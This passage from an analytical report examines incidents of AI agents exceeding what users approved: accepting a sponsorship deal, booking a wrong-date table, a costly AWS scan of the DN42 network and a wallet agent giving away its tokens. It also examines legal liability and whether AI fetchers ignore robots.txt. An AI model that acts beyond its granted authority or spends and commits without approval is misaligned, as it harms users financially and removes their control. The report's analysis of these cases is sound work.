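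According to that account, the user had approved a goal that could only be reached by persuading other people. That approval covered writing to strangers and discussing terms, and it would have covered agreeing to a coffee. It did not cover a five-figure sponsorship, even if the sponsorship made a meeting more likely. The account mentions no budget. A confirmation step on the user's card would have come too late, because the agent needed only an email account to send the other party a written acceptance, and it had already done so.

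CommBox argues that human approval does not solve this problem, because the person only reviews a decision the agent has already made. This is a fair description of a user who reads the log the next morning, but it is wrong about one who sees a draft acceptance before the agent sends it. An unsent acceptance binds nobody, so that user has complete control over whether there is a deal.

Benning had a similar but smaller problem, and her case has a named witness. She had asked Instinct to handle her dinner reservations while she was in New York. It notified her that it had gone ahead and booked a table, although it had information about her other plans for that night. The restaurant's no-show fee was $50 per person. At her request, the agent cancelled and asked the restaurant to waive the fee. The restaurant agreed, so she paid nothing. Making bookings was plainly part of the agent's task,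 but it chose the wrong date.

### A bill of $6,531 for scanning a hobby network

DN42 is a network run by volunteers who use it to practise the technology behind the internet's main connections. On 9 May 2026, a user called JertLinc3522 opened a request on the site where DN42's members keep their registry. The user introduced itself as a friendly AI agent and said its own user had asked it to join DN42, get fully connected and create an index of the network. It asked an administrator to register it, saying that its instructions prevented it from writing code in shared repositories. It gave a deadline of the following week, when its key to Amazon Web Services (AWS) would expire. AWS rents out computing by the hour and by the gigabyte.

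Lan Tian (2026) described the incident from the network's side in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. Members told the agent to read the registration guide and ask its owner for permission. It later submitted a registration and set up machines on AWS to scan from. After about 24 hours, the operator shut it down, writing that the cost was too high and asking members to accept the registration so that a smaller agent could start again with a restricted key. On 10 May, someone claiming to be the operator emailed the DN42 mailing list, gave the AWS bill as $6,531.30 and asked for donations in cryptocurrency. The members refused.

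If all the charges fell within those 24 hours, the agent was spending about $270 an hour. The goal had no obvious stopping point. In the post, Lan Tian works out how long it would take to scan one block of addresses, fd00::/8, which contains 2<sup>120</sup> of them, or about 10<sup>36</sup>. At a billion addresses a second, trying them all would take some 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> years. Scanning only the addresses that members actually use would be far quicker, but it is unclear from "an index of the network" which scan the operator wanted.

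It is less clear than with the eggs that the agent exceeded its approval. The operator had supplied the AWS key for this task, and so had approved some spending. Nobody has published the original instructions, and the agent's description of them mentions a rule about code and a deadline, but no spending limit. The fairest complaint is that no one expects to pay thousands of dollars for an index of a hobby network, and that the agent could have said what its plan would cost before carrying it out.

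Lan Tian and other members saw the agent's requests as they arrived, so its conduct on the network is well supported, but the size of the bill comes from a single email whose writer wanted money. The word "bankrupted" in the headline is a joke, as nothing published shows that the operator became insolvent. The agent may also not have been responsible for the whole bill. According to Lan Tian, members amused themselves by "gaslighting" the agent, wasting its outgoing AWS traffic, for which Amazon charges, and trying tarpits on it, which are traps that keep automated visitors busy with endless worthless material. To that extent outsiders were working against the operator, and the case is not purely one of ordinary misbehaviour.

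### A gift of 52 million tokens

Lobstar Wilde was a trading program with its own wallet on Solana, a public blockchain. Its creator, Nik Pash, works at OpenAI on tools for people who build agents. On 22 February 2026, three days after it went live, an X user who called himself Treasure David replied to one of its posts and asked for four SOL, Solana's currency, worth about $310, to treat his uncle's tetanus. The agent sent him 52.4 million LOBSTAR tokens, all it held of the token named after it.

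SetMyClaw's *An AI Agent Just Sent $250K to a Stranger on X* values the transferred tokens at both $441,788 and $250,000, or about 0.84 and 0.48 cents each. The price of a token only days old can easily move that far in a short time. SetMyClaw, a company that installs AI assistants for clients, suggests that $250,000 was the "realized value", which would mean that someone had sold the tokens for that sum. But it also reports that they were still in the recipient's wallet on 24 February, so at least one of these statements must be wrong. The crypto news site Cointelegraph put the sum realised at about $40,000.

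A gap that wide is quite possible, because a quoted price applies only to a small sale. Many tokens trade against a shared pool, and their price falls as people sell into it. In the simplest design, selling *n* tokens into a pool that already holds *N* brings in a fraction *N*/(*N* + *n*) of their value at the quoted price. Selling five times as many tokens as the pool holds therefore brings in a sixth of that value, and $40,000 is roughly a sixth of $250,000. Pash could not have sold the tokens for the headline figures either, so his real loss was probably much nearer the lowest number than the highest.

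Pash said that the agent's session had crashed and its memory had reset on restarting, so it no longer knew how large a balance it held and treated the request as a routine transaction. He denied that this was prompt injection. The plea may well have been a scam, but even a successful scam for $310 does not explain a transfer worth hundreds of times as much. Anyone can check the transfer on the public blockchain, though Pash's account is the only evidence for its cause. Nobody could reverse the payment, and SetMyClaw does not report the recipient returning any of it.

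The table sets out how far each user's approval had gone.

| | Goal | Basket or terms | Final payment or acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fowler's eggs | Search only | A trial basket on another site | Not approved, and the agent did not ask |
| Benning's swimsuit | Search only | Not approved | Not approved, though the agent asked |
| Smith's eggs | The groceries on his list | Approved without noticing the eggs | Approved |
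| The Davos sponsorship | A meeting | Not approved | Not approved |
| The DN42 scan | An index of the network | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| The LOBSTAR transfer | Running a trading wallet | Left to the agent | Left to the agent |

A column for budgets would be empty, because no account of these six cases mentions the user setting one.

### Cards, bank accounts and refunds

American law protects consumers fairly well against thieves who use their accounts, but much less against people they have given access to. An AI agent looks more like someone who was given access.

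For bank accounts and debit cards, the main rules are the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it. A consumer who promptly reports a lost or stolen card usually bears no more than $50 of the loss. This protection covers only unauthorised transfers, meaning those that someone other than the consumer initiated without actual authority and that brought the consumer no benefit. A transfer does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it the card, code or other means of access, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person was no longer authorised. Under the regulation's official commentary, a consumer who lends a card to a relative or co-worker is fully liable if that person goes beyond the permission given.

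It is unclear how this rule applies to an agent, because the regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and a program is neither. A bank could argue that the consumer initiated the transfer using software, so it was never unauthorised, or that the company behind the agent initiated it using access the consumer had furnished. Under either argument, the consumer bears the loss, at least until they notify the bank. The consumer might reply that they furnished access only for searching, not for buying, but this is nearly the same as the co-worker's case.

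Fowler's card was a credit card, so it came under the Truth in Lending Act, which caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct leads others reasonably to believe that the person may act for the cardholder. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man let a business associate use his card and told him to charge no more than $500, but the associate charged about $5,300. An Alabama appeals court held the cardholder responsible because he had handed over the card voluntarily. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a federal appeals court reached a similar result after a pilot charged about $89,000 of jet fuel for flights that his permission did not cover.

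Both cases deal with someone who exceeds a private limit that the seller cannot see, though neither involved software. Instacart received an order from Fowler's account, paid for with his saved card and addressed to his home. Under these precedents he would probably have had to pay for the eggs, and he had also received a benefit because they were delivered to him.

A cardholder can also dispute a charge as a billing error, normally by writing to the card issuer within 60 days of the statement. This helps when the amount is wrong or the goods never arrive, but not when the shop delivered exactly what the agent ordered. Card networks run their own dispute schemes, in which the shop can respond with evidence that the order came from the customer's usual account and address. If the agent used a saved login, the shop automatically has that evidence. A shop may still refund a small order to keep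 a customer.

The other payments fall largely outside these rules. Store credit is neither a bank account nor a credit card, so Benning had to rely on the shop's returns policy. AWS makes customers responsible for activity under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, unless AWS has broken the agreement. The DN42 operator argued that a refund was due because the agent, not a human, had made the mistake, but that makes no difference under those terms. AWS can still waive a bill as a courtesy.

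American courts have long allowed people to recover money they paid by mistake, unless the recipient has innocently changed their position in reliance on it. The irreversibility of a blockchain transfer does not cancel the recipient's debt, so SetMyClaw is wrong that no legal mechanism could force the return of Pash's tokens. Pash would still have to find Treasure David, sue him wherever he lives and prove that the agent's error counts as his own mistake. He would also have to explain why he had not accepted the risk of such a gift when he let the agent operate with a wallet.

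### Contracts that software makes

The Davos agreement raises the question of whether an AI agent can bind someone to a contract, regardless of how anyone paid. Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law of 1999. It defines an electronic agent as a program that initiates an action or responds to electronic messages without a person reviewing each step, and provides that such programs can form a contract even if no human was aware of what they did. Under a federal statute of 2000, a contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

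Most of the argument is about that condition. The drafters of the 1999 law thought of an electronic agent as a tool whose user is responsible for what it does. The American Law Institute's restatement of agency law, which judges often follow, also treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. On this view, the user made the Davos agreement through a program, as someone might through a badly configured ordering system, and is bound by it. But the drafters were thinking of software that follows its preset programming. They noted that later programs might act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left those cases to the courts.

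If a court treated the agent more like a human employee, the sponsor would have to show that the agent had authority to accept the deal. The user gave it no actual authority to agree to a sponsorship, so the sponsor would have to rely on apparent authority. That would depend on what the user had done to make the agent's acceptance believable, such as giving it an email account in their name and letting it negotiate for days. A sponsor who knew it was dealing with an AI agent sent to arrange a meeting would have a weaker claim than one who thought it was writing to the user.

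The user might also plead mistake. Courts sometimes release a party from a contract made in error when the other side knew of the error or had reason to know. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered such a claim about trades between two programs, which had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. The judges asked what the programmer on the winning side had known when he wrote the code, concluded that he had not set out to exploit anyone's mistake, and let the trades stand. Their approach relied on the software being deterministic, so that its behaviour followed from what the programmer had written. When a language model accepts a sponsorship, nobody has written its message in advance, so it is much less clear whose knowledge would count.

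The 1999 law lets an individual undo an error made when dealing with someone else's program, such as ordering 100 items instead of 10 on a site that offers no chance to correct it. It has no equivalent protection for a person whose own program made the error.

### Whether authority ends with the task

Most of these rules reflect the view that a user who gives an agent access has authorised what the agent does with it. There are good reasons for this view. The user chose the agent, benefits when it works, and can withhold the card. The shop sees only a valid login and payment, so it cannot tell that the customer typed "find" and not "buy". If a private instruction could undo a sale, anyone who regretted a purchase could blame their agent, and honest shops would bear the cost.

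The opposing view is that an agent has authority only for the task it was given. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. Websites commonly give a program access by issuing a token, a piece of data that the program presents in place of a password. The user may have approved the agent's token weeks earlier, and it still works at the checkout. The retailer's record shows an order from the customer's account, the payment service's shows a charge, and the agent provider's shows the instruction not to buy. All three records can be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task.

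The law of agency already draws this distinction for people. An assistant with the company card has actual authority only to do what they reasonably believe their employer wants, so holding the card does not give them permission to buy when they were sent to compare prices. It would be strange to infer that Fowler wanted those eggs just because he had once saved a card with Instacart. The view that authority ends with the task is clearly the better description of what users agree to.

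On these facts, Instacart should keep the money and OpenAI should reimburse Fowler. An employer may have to honour a purchase that an assistant was not authorised to make, and then recover the money from the assistant. Fowler cannot recover money from a program, but he can look to the company that provides it. OpenAI had promised a confirmation before purchases, could have enforced one for every user, and admitted that it had failed. Fowler could have prevented the order only by staying at his desk and watching the agent, which would have defeated the purpose of paying for it. The argument for reimbursement is weaker for Pash and the DN42 operator, who set up their own agents and chose what to connect them to. In no published account of either case did another company promise to check with them first.

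Providers' terms, by contrast, generally leave users to bear the losses. Instinct's critics have noted that its terms make the user liable for the assistant's errors. OpenAI's consumer terms offer the service without warranties and have limited the company's liability to $100 or what the customer paid over the previous year, whichever is more. That would cover a dozen eggs but not a $31,000 sponsorship. Few people would go to court over the eggs or the bikini, so the company that could most cheaply prevent such purchases has little financial reason to do so beyond keeping its customers.

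Researchers at T54, whose work Fortune (2026) reported, call part of this problem a "guarantee gap". Safety work on a model can make a bad payment less likely but cannot rule it out, so users need an enforceable limit on their losses before they hand over a bank account. Without one, the researchers argue, people will sensibly confine agents to low-risk tasks. Benning's experience only partly supports this. She said Instinct functions perfectly 90 per cent of the time. Few people would accept that failure rate from a bank, but she had gone on letting it shop and book flights.

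Regulation E allows a consumer to end someone's authority by notifying the bank, but the notice covers everything that person does with the account, so a consumer cannot use it to let an agent search today and buy tomorrow. The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, comes closer to allowing such limits. According to Luitel, it describes agents whose authority is documented, limited and revocable, and would generally require them to keep real-time records of their actions for users. It would not expressly require evidence that links the user's instruction to the retailer's and the payment service's records. Google's payment protocol for agents helps create such evidence, but it does not determine who bears the loss.

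## What robots.txt asks, and whether it applies to agents

Users can let an agent spend their own money, but they can't decide what a website's owner permits. Many owners use robots.txt to state their wishes to automated visitors. The third test for misbehaviour is whether an agent has broken an outsider's rule. Whether fetching a page against the owner's wishes meets that test depends on what sort of rule the file contains and whether the rule is meant for agents.

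### From an overloaded server to a standard

In 1994 crawlers were overwhelming the website that Martijn Koster ran. A crawler is a program that fetches pages automatically and in bulk, usually by following links. Koster's remedy was a plain text file at a fixed address on each site, listing the paths that crawlers should leave alone. According to *The Case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, a paper for a workshop on internet standards, other webmasters refined the idea, search engines adopted it, and it worked by custom for more than twenty years. In September 2022 it became a proposed standard, RFC 9309, which Koster wrote with three Google employees.

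*Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022) defines the file as a set of groups, each with one or more user-agent lines that name crawlers, followed by allow and disallow lines that give paths on the site. A crawler uses the group that names it, or combines the groups if several do. If none does, it uses the group marked with an asterisk, and if there is no such group, no rules apply to it. It then compares each rule in its group with the path of the page it is trying to fetch, starting from the first character. The longest matching rule applies, and an allow line takes precedence over an equivalent disallow line. If no rule matches, the crawler may fetch the page.

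If the server replies that it has no robots.txt, the crawler may fetch anything. But if the server fails to answer properly, the crawler must not fetch anything from the site. Crawlers may keep a copy of the file, normally for no more than 24 hours, so a new restriction can take a day to take effect.

Koster and colleagues write that crawlers "are requested to honor" these rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". A web server will still send a disallowed page to any program that requests it. Owners who want to keep people out need a password or something similar, and listing a private path in robots.txt shows everybody where it is. The standard uses the word MUST, in capitals, many times to state what a program has to do to comply with it, but compliance is voluntary.

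The standard covers "automatic clients known as crawlers". Its example of a crawler is a search engine's program that follows links recursively, and it mentions the browser as a client that displays a page. The standard was published in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people needed to decide whether a program that opens a page by itself to answer someone's question is more like a crawler or a browser.

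### A sample file

Suppose the owner of a cookery site publishes this file, using the names of three OpenAI programs:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /members/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Disallow: /recipes/
Allow: /recipes/free/

User-agent: ChatGPT-User
Disallow: /recipes/
```

OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect pages it may use to train its models, OAI-SearchBot to find pages for ChatGPT's search results, and ChatGPT-User to open pages when a user's question requires it. Each now requests a free recipe at /recipes/free/lentil-soup.

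GPTBot has its own group, whose single rule matches every path on the site, so it should not fetch the recipe or anything else. For OAI-SearchBot, two rules match the recipe. The disallow path is nine characters long and the allow path is fourteen, so the longer allow rule applies and the soup can appear in search results. A paid recipe at /recipes/paid/duck would match only the disallow rule. The asterisk group covers any crawler that the file doesn't name, and such a crawler may read every recipe, free or paid.

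The owner presumably meant the /members/ rule to apply to every crawler, but a crawler with its own group follows only that group, not the asterisk group. GPTBot still has to stay out because its own rule covers the whole site, but the members' pages are open to the other two. The owner should have repeated the /members/ rule in each group.

That leaves ChatGPT-User. Suppose a reader asks ChatGPT how long the lentils should simmer, and the answer is on the page. The file disallows all recipes for ChatGPT-User and has no allow line that makes an exception for this one, so the visit breaks the rules if the standard applies. People disagree about whether the standard covers a visit prompted by a user's question.

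Robots.txt relies on programs giving their real names in the user-agent string, a line of text they send to the site. Calvano's *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (2025) notes that some bots identify themselves there while others try to hide what they are doing. An agent that presents itself as ordinary Chrome matches no named group. Search Engine Journal's *Google-Agent* reports that Google is experimenting with cryptographic signatures, which are much harder to fake than a user-agent string.

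### Fetching a page because somebody asked

The disputed programs are user-triggered fetchers, Google's term for programs that fetch a page because a person's request called for it. The category is wider than AI and includes a tool that reads web pages aloud and one that checks whether people own the sites they claim to own. In its overview of these programs, Google contrasts crawlers, which discover and scan sites automatically, with fetchers, which "typically make a single request on behalf of a user".

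OpenAI used to suggest that ChatGPT-User followed robots.txt. Search Engine World's *OpenAI*, a copy of the company's documentation from March 2025, introduces a list of "the following robots.txt tags" that site owners could use to manage their content. The list covered all three programs, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. OpenAI changed the wording in December 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Bots Make Robots.txt Decisions More Granular*. The sentence introducing the list on OpenAI's own page now mentions only OAI-SearchBot and GPTBot, and the page adds for ChatGPT-User: "Because these actions are initiated by a user, robots.txt rules may not apply."

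OpenAI's wording leaves it free to obey the file or not, so a site owner can't tell from it whether a disallow line will work. PPC Land went further and took the wording to mean that ChatGPT-User will ignore the file. *Google-Agent* says the opposite, that ChatGPT-User respects robots.txt, but OpenAI's page does not support that.

Google went further when it added Google-Agent to its list of user-triggered fetchers on 20 March 2026. Google states on that list that these fetchers "generally ignore robots.txt rules" because a user requested the fetch. Agents that run on Google's servers use Google-Agent to browse and carry out tasks, and the first product to use it was Project Mariner, an experimental browsing tool.

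Anthropic, by contrast, states that its bots honour robots.txt. Its documentation, which Search Engine Roundtable's *Anthropic Updates Crawler Docs* (2026) dates to about 20 February, describes three bots. ClaudeBot collects training data, Claude-SearchBot improves search results, and Claude-User opens pages when people ask Claude questions. Anthropic says that a site owner who disallows Claude-User will stop Claude from retrieving the site's content for a user's query. Since 30 October 2026, it has also recognised a general signal by which owners can refuse AI training, though a rule that names ClaudeBot takes priority over that signal.

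Anthropic's promise covers only the three programs on that page. A fourth name, Claude-Agent, belongs to the browsers that Anthropic hosts so that Claude can complete tasks. These include the browser of Claude Duet, an agent that drafts messages and handles business tasks. Anthropic deals with them in a separate document. So the promise applies when a chatbot looks up a recipe on the cookery site, but not when an agent shops for the lentils.

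Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, says its fetcher generally ignores robots.txt, according to Search Engine Journal's article on Anthropic. Fingerprint, a company that sells bot detection, writes in its directory *Detectable AI Assistant Bots* that Meta's fetcher "may bypass" the file.

Companies set these policies, and the language model normally has no part in them. The model issues a tool call containing an address, and the program that fetches the page either checks robots.txt or doesn't. When Google-Agent opens a disallowed page, it is working as Google intended, so the fetch is poor evidence that a safeguard inside the model has failed. It can still count as a violation in published figures. Search Engine Journal notes that TollBit, a company that works for publishers, counts any request for a disallowed address as a bypass, whatever the operator's policy.

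People who run OpenClaw on their own computers have no such operator. Whether their agent checks robots.txt depends on the tools they have installed, and probably few of these users have thought about it.

### Whether an agent is the user's browser

The argument for letting agents ignore robots.txt is that they are like browsers. Someone who types an address into Chrome gets the page whatever robots.txt contains, and on this view an agent is just another way for the same person to get it. The argument depends on three premises: robots.txt does not bind a person using a browser, the visitor is the user when an agent fetches a page for them, and such a visit does not differ from an ordinary one in any way that the file is meant to control.

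Nobody disputes that people with browsers may ignore robots.txt. Most have never heard of it.

The claim that the user is the visitor is convincing when somebody pastes a link and asks for a summary, because the user has chosen the page. It is less convincing when the user has only asked a question, because the agent then chooses the pages, and the user may never learn which ones it read. It also can't be enough that a person started the program, since people start every crawler, including the ones that overwhelmed Koster's site. The agent on the DN42 hobby network was carrying out its user's request to index the whole network. If a request like that made an agent count as a fetcher instead of a crawler, anyone could avoid robots.txt by having an agent do their crawling.

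Publishers mostly dispute that an agent's visit is ordinary. They object that one request can trigger many fetches, that no person sees the page, and that the site loses a human visitor.

Perplexity has more or less conceded that nobody sees the page when an AI agent visits it. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reported that Perplexity, in its dispute with Amazon, accused the retailer of trying to block its product because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising. Perplexity meant this as mockery, but it is exactly the complaint of a publisher whose advertising pays for its articles. That complaint can't settle what robots.txt covers, because few people would say the file should stop a reader with an ad blocker or a blind reader who has the page read aloud.

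The lost visit matters most financially. Someone who has read the simmering time in ChatGPT has no reason to open the cookery site, where they might have looked at another recipe or bought a subscription. Koster designed robots.txt in 1994 to protect servers from traffic, and an operator could argue that it was never meant to protect revenue. But AI companies have already accepted a wider use. OpenAI treats a disallow line for GPTBot as a statement that a site's content should not be used to train its models, which has nothing to do with server load. Since OpenAI accepts that owners may use the file to control how their content is used, it is not well placed to argue that the file covers only traffic when the content goes into an answer.

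Applying robots.txt to every tool that reads a page for a person would have a drawback, because site owners could then decide what software people use to read the public web. Some owners have an interest in that choice. Amazon, for example, has launched its own AI agents. But any single user would lose little, because an assistant that finds a disallow line can tell the user and give them the link to open in a browser.

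### Forty pages for one question, and a visit every night

A user might ask an agent which quiet dishwashers last longest, and the agent might read forty pages to find out. If the pages are on forty sites, each site receives one request, which would not look unusual. If all forty are on one review site, the agent has probably followed links from the index to the reviews, which is how Koster and colleagues describe what a crawler does. The total number of pages therefore matters less than how many are on one site and who picked them. If the user had supplied the forty links, the agent would be much more comparable to a browser.

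Forty requests are no burden to a modern server. Some operators, including Anthropic, respect an unofficial line in robots.txt that specifies a pause between requests, and with a one-second pause the agent would finish in under a minute. But if 10,000 people ask similar questions, the review site receives 400,000 requests. To the site's owner, this is crawler traffic, even though each request is made for a person. The agent's operator could cut the total to forty by storing copies of the pages for later users. But a company that stores pages to answer future questions is running a search index, and OpenAI and Google both accept that robots.txt applies to crawlers that collect pages for search indexes.

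The example also shows that two of the publishers' objections, extra traffic and lost visits, mostly apply in different cases. A person researching dishwashers might have opened four of those pages, so the other 36 got extra traffic from the agent but lost no reader. A user who pastes a single link and asks for a summary adds almost no traffic, but would quite likely have read the page. The lost visit is therefore most plausible when the agent most resembles a browser. A publisher who objects to lost visits has to argue that robots.txt should cover even a single fetch of a page that the user chose, which is the hardest position to defend.

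Scheduled tasks raise a different problem. Chris Boyd set up his agent to prepare a news digest every morning. Claude Duet sends its users a morning brief and checks their connected accounts every few hours, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Duet AI agent to manage work in the background*. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) describes background routines that run while the user is away. Robots.txt has little to do with a user's own inbox, but an agent with a browser could also visit public pages on a schedule.

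Suppose a user tells an agent once to check the price of a bicycle at three shops every night. The user chose the pages, and the agent will make about 1,100 fetches a year, which is a negligible load. But nobody is waiting for the results when the agent runs, and the user may have already bought a bicycle and forgotten the instruction.

OpenAI says ChatGPT-User does not crawl the web "in an automatic fashion", so a nightly run, which is automatic in any normal sense of the word, doesn't fit that description. Google is less strict, and its list of user-triggered fetchers includes Feedfetcher, which it describes as crawling news feeds. But publishers put out feeds so that programs will collect them, so Feedfetcher's place on the list doesn't show that a bicycle shop has agreed to a visit every night.

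Three fetches are still not a crawl when they run on a schedule, but the schedule removes the best reason for exempting them from robots.txt, which is that a person wants to read the page now. It also makes compliance very easy, because the agent has all night to check robots.txt and can tell the user in the morning that one of the shops asks bots to stay away.

### Amazon and the Comet browser

An American appeals court has ruled on whether the user counts as the visitor when an agent visits a site for them, though the case was not about robots.txt. In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a browser with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon in a customer's own account. Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that it would not permit this, and told the company again afterwards. The dispute was largely about identification. The Assistant did not identify itself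 in its user-agent string, so Amazon could not recognise it and could not easily block it.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian statute. On 9 March 2026 a district judge temporarily barred the Assistant from Amazon. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised the access, even if its customers had. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), with Judge Milan Smith writing for a panel of three.

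The decision depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the customer's computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Perplexity compared this to shopping with Apple's browser, Safari, which can fill in a customer's address and card details. It said no one accuses Apple of entering Amazon's computers when Safari does this. Amazon replied that Safari passively displays pages, whereas the Assistant acts autonomously, directed by Perplexity's servers.

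The panel sided with Perplexity. The statute punishes "whoever" gains access without authorisation, which means a person or an organisation, and the Assistant is neither. The panel therefore treated the Assistant as a tool and concluded that the customer had used it to enter Amazon's computers. The judges added that, on Amazon's reading, customers who ask an agent to shop for them might be guilty of helping to commit a federal crime, and they doubted that Congress had intended that.

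McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, had earlier called the district court's reasoning "shockingly poor". The appeal ruling was better, but Smith deliberately kept it narrow. The panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. It did not consider other kinds of claim, and it noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

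The ruling gives only limited support to the browser comparison for robots.txt. It supports the claim that the user is the visitor, but only under an anti-hacking law and for an agent inside a browser on the user's own machine. Google-Agent and Claude Duet browse from their makers' servers, so Google and Anthropic could not make Perplexity's main argument, that none of its computers ever contacted Amazon's. The panel also expressly left open what would follow if a company had more control over its agent.

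Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling should not "occupy the field" when there is so little case law, according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The lawsuit continues in the district court, where Amazon has amended its claims. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Such a claim could get around the August ruling, because an employee who enters Amazon's computers is acting for Perplexity and is not a customer. By 1 December the judge had narrowed the suit but let Amazon proceed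 over the iPhone and iPad version of the Assistant (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

### Ziff Davis and the legal weight of the file

Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET, PCMag and IGN, sued OpenAI in April 2025, mainly for copying its articles to train models. It also argued that OpenAI had broken the Digital Millennium Copyright Act by ignoring the publisher's robots.txt files. The Act forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A measure does that if, in its normal operation, it requires a person to use some information or process, with the copyright owner's authority, to get at the work, as a password clearly does.

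In December 2025 Sidney Stein, a federal district judge in New York, dismissed this claim. He compared robots.txt to a sign that asks people to keep off the grass. However clear the sign is, it does not control access to the lawn, so a person who walks past it has not circumvented anything. This must be right as a description of the technology, and Koster and colleagues had written much the same in the standard. The ruling does not bind other courts and did not decide whether OpenAI's copying infringed copyright. Ziff Davis's infringement claims continued alongside those of other publishers and authors.

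Robots.txt has more legal weight in Europe, at least for training, though the two relevant rules were not written with shopping agents in mind. EU copyright law lets companies mine lawfully accessible text unless the owner has reserved the right, and owners of online material must do so in a machine-readable form. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to using crawlers that follow robots.txt as the 2022 standard defines it.

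In the United States, an operator's promises may matter more than the robots.txt file itself. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers about what they do. If Claude-User fetched pages that robots.txt disallowed, critics could point to Anthropic's published statement, although the Commission would still have to show that consumers, and not just site owners, had been misled. OpenAI has said only that the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, so it would be hard to show that the company had broken its word.

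## How often AI fetchers disregard robots.txt

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have different written policies on robots.txt, but site owners mostly care which pages the companies' programs request. Most published figures on how often AI fetchers disregard robots.txt come from TollBit, a company that monitors automated visitors for publishers. Its successive figures of 3, 13 and 30 per cent count different things, so they don't establish a steep rise. None of them measures how likely an AI fetcher is to ignore a rule that applies to it.

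### Five figures and their denominators

TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) reported that 13.26 per cent of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3 per cent in the last quarter of 2024. These bots include crawlers that collect training data and build search indexes, as well as programs that fetch a page to answer somebody's question. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* reported that TollBit's figure for the last quarter of 2025 was 30 per cent of all AI bot scrapes, and 42 per cent for ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's user-triggered fetcher. In Europe, about 15 per cent of identified AI page fetchers reached disallowed addresses in the first half of 2026, according to PPC Land (2026).

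| Period | Figure | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 3.3% | Requests by all AI bots |
| April to June 2025 | 13.26% | Requests by all AI bots |
| October to December 2025 | 30% | Scrapes by all AI bots |
| October to December 2025 | 42% | Scrapes by ChatGPT-User |
| January to June 2026, Europe only | about 15% | Identified page fetchers, not their requests |

WIRED gave a different figure for the last quarter of 2025, "more than 13 percent" of bot requests. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* gives the same 30 and 42 per cent figures as Digiday, and TollBit had already published 13 per cent for the spring. WIRED most likely used the spring figure by mistake.

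The 30 and 15 per cent figures measure different things, so the apparent fall does not show an improvement. The European figure of 15 per cent excludes training crawlers and counts fetchers, so a program that opened one disallowed page may count as much as one that opened a million. If TollBit tracked twenty such programs, 15 per cent would be three of them. PPC Land names three bots with especially poor records: ChatGPT-User, ByteDance's Bytespider and Youbot, from the AI search company You.com. Each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites whose robots.txt files named it. This is a share of sites, and a single disallowed fetch in six months could be enough for a site to be counted.

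The summary page of TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) advertised a fourfold increase in "bots ignoring robots.txt", but the underlying figure counts requests. A few active bots could have caused the whole increase, even if no more bots ignored the file than before. TollBit also gave a raw count of over 26 million scrapes for March 2025. That count would grow with traffic even if every bot behaved as before.

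### Why the share can rise when behaviour doesn't change

Even the two figures that share a denominator are hard to compare, because the proportion of requests that bypass robots.txt depends on how many pages site owners disallow as well as on how often bots obey. Suppose bots want 1,000 pages, owners disallow 400 of them, and the bots obey half the time. They request 600 permitted pages and 200 disallowed ones, so a quarter of their 800 requests bypass the file. If owners disallow 800 pages and the bots still obey half the time, they request 200 permitted pages and 400 disallowed ones, and the proportion rises to two-thirds.

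In general, if owners disallow a fraction *d* of the pages that bots want, and the bots fetch a fraction *p* of those pages anyway, the share of requests that bypass the file is

*dp* / (1 − *d* + *dp*)

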